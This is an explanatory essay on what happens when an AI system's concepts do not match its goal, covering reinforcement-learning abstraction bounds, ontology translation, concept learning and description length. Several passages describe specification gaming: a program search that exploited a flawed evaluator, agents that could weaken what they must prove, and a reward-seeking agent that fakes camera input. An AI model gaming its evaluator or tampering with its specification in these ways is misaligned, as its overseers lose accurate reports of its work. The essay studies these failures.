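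What a word refers to also depends on the nature of the thing itself. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers has a different chemical composition from water. In 1750, before anyone could have detected the difference, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have had the same thoughts about what each called "water". But on Putnam's view, they were referring to different liquids. So experts can be wrong too, since a metal that passed every ancient test for gold but had a different composition was never gold.

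If Putnam is right, "plant elms" can be a definite goal for a gardener who can't recognise an elm. But having a definite goal doesn't help the gardener pick out the right trees. Choosing at random from an equal mixture of elm and beech saplings, the gardener will be right half the time. To do better, the gardener has to notice there is a choice to make, show the saplings to an expert, understand the answer and act on it. None of these steps requires a concept of elms beyond the word.

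The crate machine could do the same with a lamp that the laboratory turns red for contaminated crates. It would need a feature for the lamp's colour and a rule for acting on it. If the laboratory tests every crate perfectly, the machine can be right 100% of the time. If the laboratory can test only one crate in ten, the machine is right about 55% of the time, because it has to guess about the rest. The lamp raises the accuracy the machine can reach by supplying new information, but only while the laboratory keeps testing crates.

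Predicting the laboratory's answer might take fewer resources than asking for it. *Janus* (2026) describes a method for searches in which each real evaluation takes substantial resources. A language model writes programs that predict the score with little computation, and the method uses the results of real evaluations to adjust the programs' parameters and decide which programs to keep. A predictor like this can only work if its inputs vary with the answer. Photographs of saplings show the shapes of their leaves, so a system could learn to predict what an expert would call them. The crate machine's original features are independent of contamination, so no number of past verdicts would help it predict the next one. Where the inputs do contain the information, further training may give the system the missing concept, and the goal then no longer lies outside its ontology.

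### The signal and its referent

The main objection to both methods is that the system ends up optimising the verdict, which may differ from what the verdict is about. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from program search. The task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that would finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the order was valid for the transactions it included, but not that it included all of them. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of the 40 runs with that search method exploited this gap, so someone who ran it once would probably have missed the problem. More searching made it more likely that the evaluator's mistake would determine the outcome.

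Shirobokov and colleagues guard against one version of this problem. Their agents can edit the files they work with, so an agent could make its task easier by weakening the statement it has to prove. A separate program therefore checks every submission against a fixed copy of the specification. This prevents tampering, but people still have to make sure the specification states what they want. If it left out the requirement for all 100 transactions, a flawless proof wouldn't make up for the omission.

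For some problems, a better score is always progress. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, with about 40% of the improvement coming from AlphaEvolve. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Every valid solution to their optimisation problem proves an upper bound on it, and the goal was to prove a smaller upper bound than before, so there was no gap between score and goal to exploit.

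A goal about the physical world is harder to tie to a signal. The usual illustration is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its sensory inputs, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats the programs as black boxes that take in actions and put out sensory data, so nothing in them is marked as, say, a diamond. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* notes that AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing power, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If someone rewards such an agent whenever its camera shows diamonds, it can get the same reward much more easily by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera than by making them.

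More computing power would make this agent better at controlling what its camera shows. Its failure to make diamonds isn't a limit in the sense defined earlier, because another rule with the same inputs and actions might make many. But more computation will reduce the shortfall only if someone uses it in a search that ranks outcomes by how many diamonds they contain.

Arbital presents this as a restriction on one design, not on all possible agents. A machine whose world model included the laboratory could have the goal of scrapping "whatever a working test would reject". Rewiring the lamp would not serve this goal, because it wouldn't change which crates a working test would reject. But to defer to the test in this way, the machine would need several other concepts in place of the missing one, namely those of tests, of faults and of what would have happened without the rewiring.

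In an online exchange about AI systems with concepts unlike ours, one commenter suggested that it would be enough for such a system to predict people's verdicts. If it were told to improve a company in a way that people would accept, it could work out what they would count as the company, or as acceptable, by predicting their answers to questions about particular cases. Another commenter replied that predicting how people would rate an outcome is different from having the goal of bringing about outcomes they would rate highly. For example, you can know that your neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000 without wanting to give it to them.

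A third commenter doubted that the predictions would stay accurate. A system trained to match a philosopher's recorded judgements might learn to predict something that merely coincided with them, such as the contents of the computer memory where they were stored. Any mistakes will show up while the philosopher is there to give verdicts, but nothing will correct them afterwards. The response was that developers test their systems on examples kept out of training, that they would lose money if performance fell on new data, and that a person could always be present. These are good reasons to expect accurate predictions in cases that people can judge, but weaker reasons in cases that nobody can judge, where developers have no correct answers to test against. Even perfect predictions would not guarantee that the system acts on them.

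A short post, *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, suggests that an AI may already have a better concept for its goal to point to. An agent with a badly specified final goal still needs accurate concepts to pursue its instrumental goals. If it builds a second agent to protect itself, it has to give that agent an accurate model of the physical world, including some way of coping with new physics. Similarly, an AI whose final goal is to make "humans" happy, but with a garbled concept of "humans", would need an accurate concept of humans to function. If someone could connect the final goal to the accurate concept, the garbled one would no longer matter. The post doesn't propose a way to do this, and a reader asked how the AI would have acquired the accurate concepts. The idea also depends on the referent being useful to the agent for other purposes. Contamination makes no difference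 to anything else the crate machine does, so the machine would have no reason to develop an accurate concept of it.

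## What is lost when the system's categories do not match the goal's?

The crate machine can only tell light crates (grades 1 to 3) from heavy ones (grades 4 to 6), so its accuracy is at most 83% under Goal B, which is to scrap grades 5 and 6. Its categories are too coarse for this goal because they group together crates that should be handled differently. Categories can also be too fine, as when a system models particles and the goal is about diamonds. Or they can cut across the goal's categories, only partly overlapping them.

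### Categories that are too coarse

Most of the theory of coarse categories comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The usual model of the agent's world is a *Markov decision process*. At every step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This number is also roughly the agent's *planning horizon*, which is how many steps ahead matter to it.

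A *state abstraction* is a function that assigns every state to a category. An agent that relies on one has to treat all the states in a category alike. This does no harm if the states are *bisimilar*, which means that every action earns the same reward in each of them and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states (Rosas, 2026, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*). *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives the example of Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide with rewards only at the top. All the cells in a row are equally good, so the agent can ignore its column and treat the 40 cells as ten states. The crate machine could similarly ignore colour and straps under Goal B.

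Whether merging states is harmless depends on the goal. If the only reward in Upworld were in the top left corner, an agent that tracked only its row would lack relevant information about its column. It could still succeed by counting its moves, because three moves left would bring it to the left wall from any column, and it could then go up. The steriliser likewise made the missing distinction irrelevant by making every crate safe. The crate machine has no action that does this for Goal B.

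### Why errors grow with the planning horizon

Few states are exactly alike, so Abel and colleagues asked how much an agent loses by merging states that are merely similar. They compared *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the value of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose that merged states have Q-values within ε of each other for every action, and that the agent follows the best policy for the merged model. Its loss in the real world is then at most:

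loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps, illustrated here with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. First, the merged model averages over the states in each category, which can add an error of 0.01 at every step. With discounting, these errors add up to at most 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.1. Second, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. The model may underestimate the best action by 0.1 and overestimate another by 0.1, so one choice can lose 0.2. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2.

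The highest possible value is 10, so this agent loses at most a fifth of it. With the same ε, the bound is 8 out of a possible 20 when γ is 0.95. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the highest possible value is 100.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound allows. Abel and colleagues ran experiments with γ at 0.95. In Taxi, a task in which the agent drives passengers around a grid, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss, although the bound allowed a loss of at least 16 out of 20. Performance fell sharply at higher values. The agent earns nothing unless it completes the task, so it can lose everything once the merged categories hide a detail it needs. In a random world with 100 states, performance declined gradually because many policies were close to optimal.

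Checking Q-values requires solving the problem first. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a bound that depends instead on how well the merged model describes single steps. The reward error ε_R is the largest gap between a state's true reward for an action and the average that the model uses for its category. The transition error ε_T is the largest gap between the true and modelled probabilities of moving to each category, added up over the categories. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds with high probability:

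loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + estimation error)

Ignoring for now the estimation error, which comes from limited data, suppose γ is 0.9, ε_R is 0.01 and ε_T is 0.002. The reward error then contributes 2 to the bound and the transition error 1.8, though the transition error is only a fifth as large. Transition errors matter more because a wrong reward affects a single step, while a wrong prediction about the next state can affect every later step. For example, if a category includes some crates that permanently jam the conveyor belt and others that don't, the machine may lose all its future rewards. The potential loss grows with the horizon. With γ at 0.99, the same two errors contribute 200 and 1,980, while the highest possible value is 100.

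Abel and colleagues gave a similar bound, but Abel reports in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that its proof contained a mistake. Taïga and colleagues found the mistake and proved a tighter bound in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018).

A system can perform well even when the bound on its loss is too loose to be useful. Suppose the crate machine earns 1 for each correct decision under Goal B. Scrapping a grade 4 crate earns nothing, but the merged model's expected reward for it is two thirds, because two of the three heavy grades belong in the scrap. The reward error is therefore two thirds. With γ at 0.9, the bound on the loss is 133, although the machine can earn a discounted total of at most 10. Its actual loss is about 1.7 on average, since it gets one crate in six wrong. Without a useful bound, only a calculation or a test can show that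 the loss is this small. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that an agent with a coarse model can be arbitrarily worse off in the true environment.

### When more computation helps

However long the crate machine computes, its features force it to treat grade 4 crates like grade 5 crates. The best it can do is choose, for each category, the action that is most often right:

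best score = sum over categories of (share of crates in the category) × (share of those that the best action gets right)

For Goal B, this is ½ × 1 for the light crates plus ½ × ⅔ for the heavy ones, or 83%. Abel defines the loss from an abstraction in a similar way for longer tasks, by comparing the best policy overall with the best policy that treats everything in a category the same way. This definition matches what we have been calling a limit, except that it leaves out policies that use memory.

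The bound from Jiang and colleagues separates the two kinds of shortfall. More data reduces the estimation error but does not change the reward and transition errors. Suppose the machine has 9,600 records, spread evenly over its categories and its two actions. With eight categories, it has 600 records for each combination of category and action. If it distinguished all 48 kinds of crate, it would have only 100 for each combination, and the estimation error would be about 2.8 times as large. With a hundred times as much data, both estimation errors would be a tenth as large.

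Coarse categories can therefore be better when data are scarce. Covering every difference in reward can also take very many categories. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs categories by dividing the range of rewards into bands for each action. Keeping the reward error below a tenth of the range may take 100 categories with two actions and ten billion with ten actions.

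The input may still contain the detail that the system's categories leave out. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, assume that each observation comes from exactly one underlying state. Under that assumption, the input contains all the missing detail, and further training could recover it. If different states can produce the same observation, recovery may be impossible. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) proves that the error then has a minimum, which depends on how poorly the abstract states predict the values of the true states.

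Another feature may also contain the detail. Suppose the crate machine tracks how far the belt sags, to the millimetre, so that it can adjust the motor. If each weight grade produces a different sag, the machine can get Goal B completely right by using sag in its sorting rule. In that case the whole shortfall was avoidable, even though the machine's weight feature is still coarse.

### Categories that are too fine

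If a machine registers weight to the gram and every grade is a range of weights, it can sort perfectly under Goal B by grouping its categories correctly. Categories finer than the goal's don't limit how well the machine can sort. But grouping them correctly involves two separate problems. Somebody or something has to identify which grouping the goal refers to, and then the machine has to compute which group a crate belongs to.

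Very fine categories can make computation a serious problem. Expressed in terms of particles, "is a diamond" is an enormously long list of arrangements joined by "or". Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* removes this difficulty by giving its imaginary diamond-making agent unlimited computing power. It defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem of identification remains, because the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model of the world.

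Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can define the goal by counting the type 6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. This definition works in every universe the agent considers.

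The agent then observes experiments that reveal nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly. The simplest one that fits the experiments is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to produce real diamonds.

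A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and adjust its goal accordingly. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula for it. The problem could also arise well before any discovery in physics. A realistic agent would model an aircraft's wings as wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

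Identifying the goal requires information about it. A machine that distinguishes six weight grades has 64 possible rules for which grades to scrap, and one labelled crate of each grade is enough to determine which rule its builder wants. Until the machine has those labels, more computation won't help, though its best achievable score is still 100%. Under the definitions used so far, the builder can remove the shortfall by supplying data.

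Examples of diamond can't cover every case. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. If no example contains carbon-14, the rules "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" fit the examples equally well, and the programmers may never have thought about the difference. Arbital compares this to asking how much moral concern we owe chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours in some respects but not others. Knowing all the facts about their brains doesn't answer that question. Somebody has to decide what the goal should be, as with the happiness of ghosts.

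Arbital considers several ways to find the intended category. One is to restrict the agent to models written in a language that people can inspect, in the hope that diamond is a natural category in them. A program could then search for something with the right structure, such as objects with six parts of one kind that bond to four similar objects. Another is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would then need to identify the programmers in its model, which is a similar problem to identifying diamond.

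A commenter on the article objects that this last difficulty arises only because the goal is written in terms of a fixed physics. If an agent learned from experience what "programmer" means, it could use the same method again after learning new physics. This seems right for a system that learns its concepts from examples, and nobody in the discussion defends writing the goal by hand. But relearning a concept preserves only what the examples determine. It would give the agent a new way to recognise ordinary diamonds but would not settle the case of carbon-14. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

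### Categories that cut across the goal's

Suppose a system sorts animals by whether they live in water, and its goal is to pick out the mammals. It groups whales with fish and separates them from horses. How much this matters depends on how many animals are in each overlap between the system's categories and the goal's. The table below applies the formula for the best score to Goal B for different ways of dividing the six grades.

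| Groups that the machine can tell apart | Relation to grades 5 and 6 | Best rule | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 5–6 | exact match | scrap 5–6 | 100% |
| each grade separately | finer | scrap 5 and 6 | 100% |
| 1–3 and 4–6 | too coarse | scrap 4–6 | 83% |
| 1–2, 3–5 and 6 | cuts across | scrap 6 | 83% |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 and 4, 5 | cuts across | ship everything | 67% |
| odd and even | cuts across | ship everything | 67% |

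The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. In the last row, one third of odd grades and one third of even grades belong in the scrap, so knowing whether a crate's grade is odd or even provides no information about the right action. The machine does no better than if nothing in it tracked weight. In the row above, the groups provide about 0.04 bits of information, because half of the crates in grades 4 and 5 belong in the scrap and only a quarter of the others do. But scrapping is never more likely to be right than shipping, so the information doesn't improve the score.

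Two features can together express the goal exactly, even if each one alone cuts across it or is too coarse for it. Suppose the machine can distinguish grades 1 and 4 from all the others. This feature alone leaves the best score at 67%. Combined with the division into light and heavy, it separates grade 4 from grades 5 and 6, which raises the best score to 100%. Showing that each feature alone fits the goal badly therefore doesn't establish a limit. The formula has to use the groups that all the features together can distinguish.

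### Translating a goal into a new ontology

When an agent replaces its ontology, the old and new categories may relate to each other in any of these ways. De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a goal from the old ontology to the new one by finding which states in the new ontology behave most like which states in the old. The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has a table for each action, giving the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single table giving the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same sensors and actions before and after the change.

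In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 in the fourth cell and 0 in the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method searches for a map φ that assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of moving right from the third of the five cells, one can translate that cell into the old model, make the move there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction.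 The same should hold when one starts from the old model, and the two models' predictions of the sensor readings should also agree.

For every prediction, de Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A search program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch. It can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result:

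| New cell | Corresponding old cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

A new cell's utility is the average utility of the old cells it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. The fifth cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

This goal is easy to translate because the agent can detect when it is at the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the fourth new cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The 0.5 reflects how similar the middle cell is to the old third cell, and nobody decided that standing there would be half as good. The method would treat carbon-14 the same way, using a measure of similarity where the people who set the goal might want to make a choice.

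De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle of the five cells comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. A goal that depends on the difference between those cells would be lost in the translation.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors or time steps of a different length. It also treats the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct as separate from its uncertainty about which state it is in, a distinction de Blanc thinks we may want to drop.

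### Choosing how fine the categories should be

Abel wants an abstraction to be easy to find, to make decisions faster and to allow nearly optimal behaviour. Abel shows that any two of these are trivial to achieve, but balancing all three is difficult. For example, putting every state into a single category is easy and makes decisions very fast, but the agent may perform terribly.

Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing data with some loss, to adjust this balance continuously. The method compresses state-action pairs into categories, and can assign a pair to several of them with different probabilities. It minimises the number of bits the categories keep about states and actions, plus β times the *distortion*, which is how much the pairs in a category differ in their rewards and in what they lead to. Increasing β makes the categories finer.

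Rosas also proves that the error in the agent's value estimates is at most the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9, the learning error is 0.05 and the abstraction error is 0.02, the estimates are off by at most 0.7. More planning with the same categories can reduce this bound to 0.2 but no further. Rosas therefore has the agent start with coarse categories and switch to finer ones once its learning error is about as small as its abstraction error.

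Rosas tested the method on three small tasks. In Four Rooms, the agent has to find its way through connected rooms, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key before it can open a door. The third task was a version of Taxi. The table shows how much of the original set of state-action pairs effectively remained when the agent first reached optimal performance, along with two exact methods for comparison. A *homomorphism* is like bisimulation but can also match different actions in different states, such as going left in one room and right in its mirror image.

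| Task | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rosas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Bisimulation couldn't merge anything in these tasks, yet the agent performed optimally with less than a third of the original detail. This was possible because good performance only requires choosing the right actions, while bisimulation preserves the exact value of every state. In Four Rooms, the agent could mostly do without distinctions between states, and in Taxi mostly without distinctions between actions. Taxi still needed fairly fine categories, and the agent performed badly with the coarsest ones.

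Rosas also tried a task in which an agent keeps a ring of computers running by restarting those that fail. Each additional computer doubles the number of states. In larger rings, the agent needed a smaller share of the original detail to come within 1% of the best performance. The categories it kept mostly reflected local patterns of failure, such as how many neighbouring computers were down.

In these small problems, the program has a full description of every state, so it can always return to that detail and draw finer categories. But the method measures distortion by the rewards of the original task, and a new goal in Four Rooms might depend on differences between states that the agent had learned to ignore.

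## What does it cost to build a goal out of many features?

The crate machine has all the features it needs for Goal C, which is to scrap crates that are red or strapped but not both, so it can make up its shortfall through computation alone. Combining two features takes almost no computation. A goal that depends on hundreds of features in a complicated way may take an enormous amount, depending partly on which operations the system can use and whether it can store intermediate results.

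### Can learning add more than new combinations?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that learning can't increase what a mind is able to express. As Rule and Piantadosi explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), Fodor took learning a concept to mean forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them. For example, someone learning from examples what a "dax" is can test the hypothesis that it is anything small or red only if they can already think "small or red". So if a new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it, and if it isn't, the learner can't state the hypothesis or test it.

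On this view, a system can learn to serve a new goal only by combining concepts it already has. In 1981, Fodor went further and argued that nearly all concepts that have their own word, such as "carburetor", are innate, because attempts to define them in simpler terms had failed. By 2008, he held that nobody can learn even a combination like "green or triangular", because a learner would already need the concept in order to test it.

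In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) answer the 2008 argument with the example of a dancer who missed a class and must learn a routine of eight moves by watching. The dancer corrects a mental description of the routine until only one move is missing, and then notices that move. The dancer therefore has all the evidence for the full sequence before putting the sequence together, so the learning is not circular.

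In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects two more basic premises of the argument, that all learning is hypothesis testing and that every new concept must be a logical construction from old ones. An animal that feels sick after eating a new food learns to avoid that food without comparing any hypotheses. Carey's main example is number. Children first memorise "one, two, three" as a list of meaningless words, then connect the first few words to small sets of objects, and finally extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey argues that this gives them concepts they could not have defined before.

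The philosopher Georges Rey objected that such children possessed the concepts already and only needed to make them available for thought. Carey replied that this notion of possession is "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody denies that a child who ends up with a concept had the potential to acquire it.

Whether a neural network's feature counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose further training teaches the crate machine to distinguish all six weight grades. The machine could not have defined grade 4 in terms of colour, strap, light and heavy, so the grade is new relative to its old features. But the grade is a function of the scale's signal, and there was always some setting of the network's weights that would compute it. Rule and Piantadosi point out that Fodor's argument applies to neural networks in this way, since training only selects one setting from a range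 the designer fixed in advance.

### Expressive power under limited resources

Rule and Piantadosi think that both sides ask the wrong question about human minds. A *universal* system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people are universal, partly because people can learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs in them will do. A universal system has no expressive power left to gain, so learning must do something else.

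Real minds have limited time and memory, however, so learning can change what they are able to express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't express a concept that needs six. But if it combines three of them and names the result, then does the same with the other three, it can express the whole concept with two symbols. Psychologists call this *chunking*. Fodor knew that memory limits matter in practice but considered them theoretically uninteresting, though they greatly affect how hard it is to serve a goal.

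Rule and Piantadosi also treat having a concept as a matter of degree. They measure it as T − R, where T is the total information needed to specify the concept and R is the part that the learner still has to get from its environment. In their example, the text of *The Hobbit* contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can produce the book only if someone types it in, so R is about 587,000 bits. A second program can express exactly the same texts but has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, so it needs only the order in which to press them, which takes 57 bits.

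R can also be infinite. Indigo buntings have a mechanism for learning to navigate by the stars, and presumably no amount of information would enable that mechanism to represent a carburetor. If R is finite, enough information can enable the learner to represent the goal. But R doesn't measure how much computation the learner needs to use that information, which may be a lot even when R is small.

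### Description length depends on the language

T is a description length, and its value depends on the language of description. The most general version is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*:

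K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*

K_A(*x*) and K_B(*x*) are the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in A and B. The proof of the theorem uses an interpreter written in A, a program that reads and runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for *x* in B gives a program for *x* in A. The constant *c* is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. Exchanging A and B gives a bound in the other direction.

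The constant may be large. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, a goal with a 200-bit description in B may need up to 100,200 bits in A. The theorem is then nearly useless for this goal, though it would be informative about a goal that needs a billion bits. For any goal, one can design a language that gives it a one-bit description. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the programs take to run, and no similar guarantee covers the behaviour of agents that rely on such languages.

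Both languages must be universal. If a machine can only compare a weighted sum of its features with a threshold, its language isn't universal, and it can't express Goal C, however long the description.

### Parity and majority

Suppose the machine tracks 20 independent features, each present in half of all crates, and must scrap every crate that has an odd number of them. This is a *parity* goal, and Goal C is the version with two features. If "exactly one of two" is a basic operation, the machine can check for an odd number in 19 steps by applying the operation to the first two features, then to the result and the third feature, and so on.

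If the machine has only "and", "or" and "not", it can express "exactly one of *a* and *b*" as "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)". That takes four operations, so the whole calculation takes 76. If the machine can define the combination once and name it, the description of the calculation needs only the definition and 19 uses of the name. Lacking the operation then adds a fixed amount to the description's length, as in the invariance theorem.

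The goal's definition is far longer if the machine can't store intermediate results and has to use a flat list of alternatives, such as "feature 1 and not feature 2 and not feature 3…, or…". The 20 features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and half of these contain an odd number of features. No two of them can share a term, because changing any single feature turns an odd number into an even one. The list therefore needs 524,288 terms, and each has to include all 20 features.

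Knowing most of the features doesn't help with parity. Whatever the first 19 are, the last one is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so a machine that ignores even one feature gets 50% of crates right. Writing out the first 1,000 terms of the flat list raises the accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A *majority* goal can be approximated much better using only some of its features. Suppose there are 21 features, an odd number to avoid ties, and the machine must scrap every crate that has at least 11 of them. If it goes by a single feature, it gets 59% of crates right. If it goes by the majority of three features, it gets 63% right, rising to 77% with 11 features and 91% with 19. Written as a flat list, this goal needs 352,716 terms, so it looks nearly as complicated as parity. But a weighted sum can express it in one step by adding up the features and comparing the total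 with 10.5. The length of the flat list therefore doesn't predict how hard a goal is to compute or how well a partial version of it works.

### Most goals have no short description

Parity is unusual because it has a short description. With 10 yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of crate. A rule about which kinds to scrap requires a yes-or-no decision for each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, and each can describe at most one goal, so fewer than 6 in 100 million goals have a description that short. All the others need at least 1,000 bits, nearly as many as the 1,024 needed to list every decision. This is true in any language, because the argument only counts descriptions.

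With 20 features, the full list takes 1,048,576 bits. Nearly every goal defined on 20 features therefore takes more information to state than the text of *The Hobbit* contains.

The goals people care about don't seem to be typical of this set. Rule and Piantadosi's estimate for *The Hobbit* comes to about 1.2 bits per character, so a page of 3,000 characters contains around 3,600 bits. Any goal someone can explain on one page is therefore far simpler than a typical goal over 20 features. People also tend to treat similar cases alike. Under a typical goal, changing one feature of a crate reverses the right decision half the time, whereas someone who wants contaminated crates scrapped usually doesn't care what colour they are.

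Some practical goals include an arbitrary list. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 500 of about a million crates, and the recalled serial numbers follow no pattern. Specifying which crates to scrap takes about 6,200 bits, and for most such lists no choice of language can make the specification much shorter.

A page of English may also need a very long description in a system's features. "Ship only presents that the recipient will like" is short for a reader who knows about presents and people, but a system that tracks only the positions of particles would need definitions of both. We therefore can't use the counting argument to work out how long a description of people's goals would be in a particular system's features. That length depends on how closely the features match the concepts people use to state their goals.

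### Definitions that are guaranteed but enormous

Philosophers have debated a similar question about how mind relates to matter. They say that one set of properties *supervenes* on another if two things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), a forger copies a painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so this arrangement supervenes on the arrangement of molecules. The price does not, since the copy would sell for much less.

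In 1984, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that supervenience comes close to guaranteeing that one can define high-level properties in low-level terms. Glanzberg, in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, breaks the argument into three steps. The first is to write a complete low-level description of every possible thing that has some high-level property, such as being in pain, and join these descriptions with "or". Everything in pain fits one of these descriptions, and nothing else does, because under supervenience two things with the same low-level description can't differ in whether they are in pain. The second step is to show that this equivalence holds necessarily. The third and most disputed step is to conclude that pain reduces to the low-level properties.

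For the parity goal, Kim's method produces the flat list of 524,288 terms. It guarantees that a definition exists but doesn't produce a shorter one, even if there is one. If a property can arise in infinitely many physical ways, the list is infinite. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that once supervenience holds, the remaining question is whether some correct translation is "less than infinitely complex".

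Glanzberg objects that unrestricted use of infinite lists makes definition too easy, because one can often define an arbitrary set of objects, even one whose members have nothing in common except being on the list. Finite lists create the same problem for the machine. Every one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ goals over 10 features can be defined in terms of those features, so we can't judge whether a goal is natural for the machine by whether it has a definition.

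The argument also works only if each thing's low-level properties settle whether it has the high-level property. Many properties, such as being a forgery, depend on a thing's surroundings or history. Philosophers therefore often prefer *global* supervenience, which requires only that two possible worlds with all the same low-level facts also have the same high-level facts. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, proves that this weaker relation doesn't guarantee a definition of the high-level property in low-level terms, given some assumptions about which worlds are possible.

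Leuenberger introduces the idea with knives and forks on a table. Ordinary first-order logic can express that there are 17 of each, or 18 of each, but not that the numbers are equal whatever they are. That would need an "or" with a term for every number, which is possible in a language that allows infinitely long sentences. But if there is no upper bound on the size of possible worlds, some properties would need an "or" with too many alternatives to form a set, and even that language couldn't define them.

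A machine with finitely many yes-or-no features can define the goal with a finite list of feature combinations, as long as the features determine the right decision in every situation the machine will face. For example, if contaminated crates are heavy only because of how one supplier packs them, a definition of contamination based on weight will stop working when the supplier changes.

### Stating, finding and evaluating

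The length of a definition measures how much information it takes to state a goal. Someone or something also has to find the definition, and the system has to evaluate it for each new case. Stating, finding and evaluating a definition can take very different amounts of work. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so "positions from which White can force a win" has a short description, but deciding whether a position qualifies can take an astronomical amount of computation. The recall list takes thousands of bits to state, but checking a serial number against it takes an instant.

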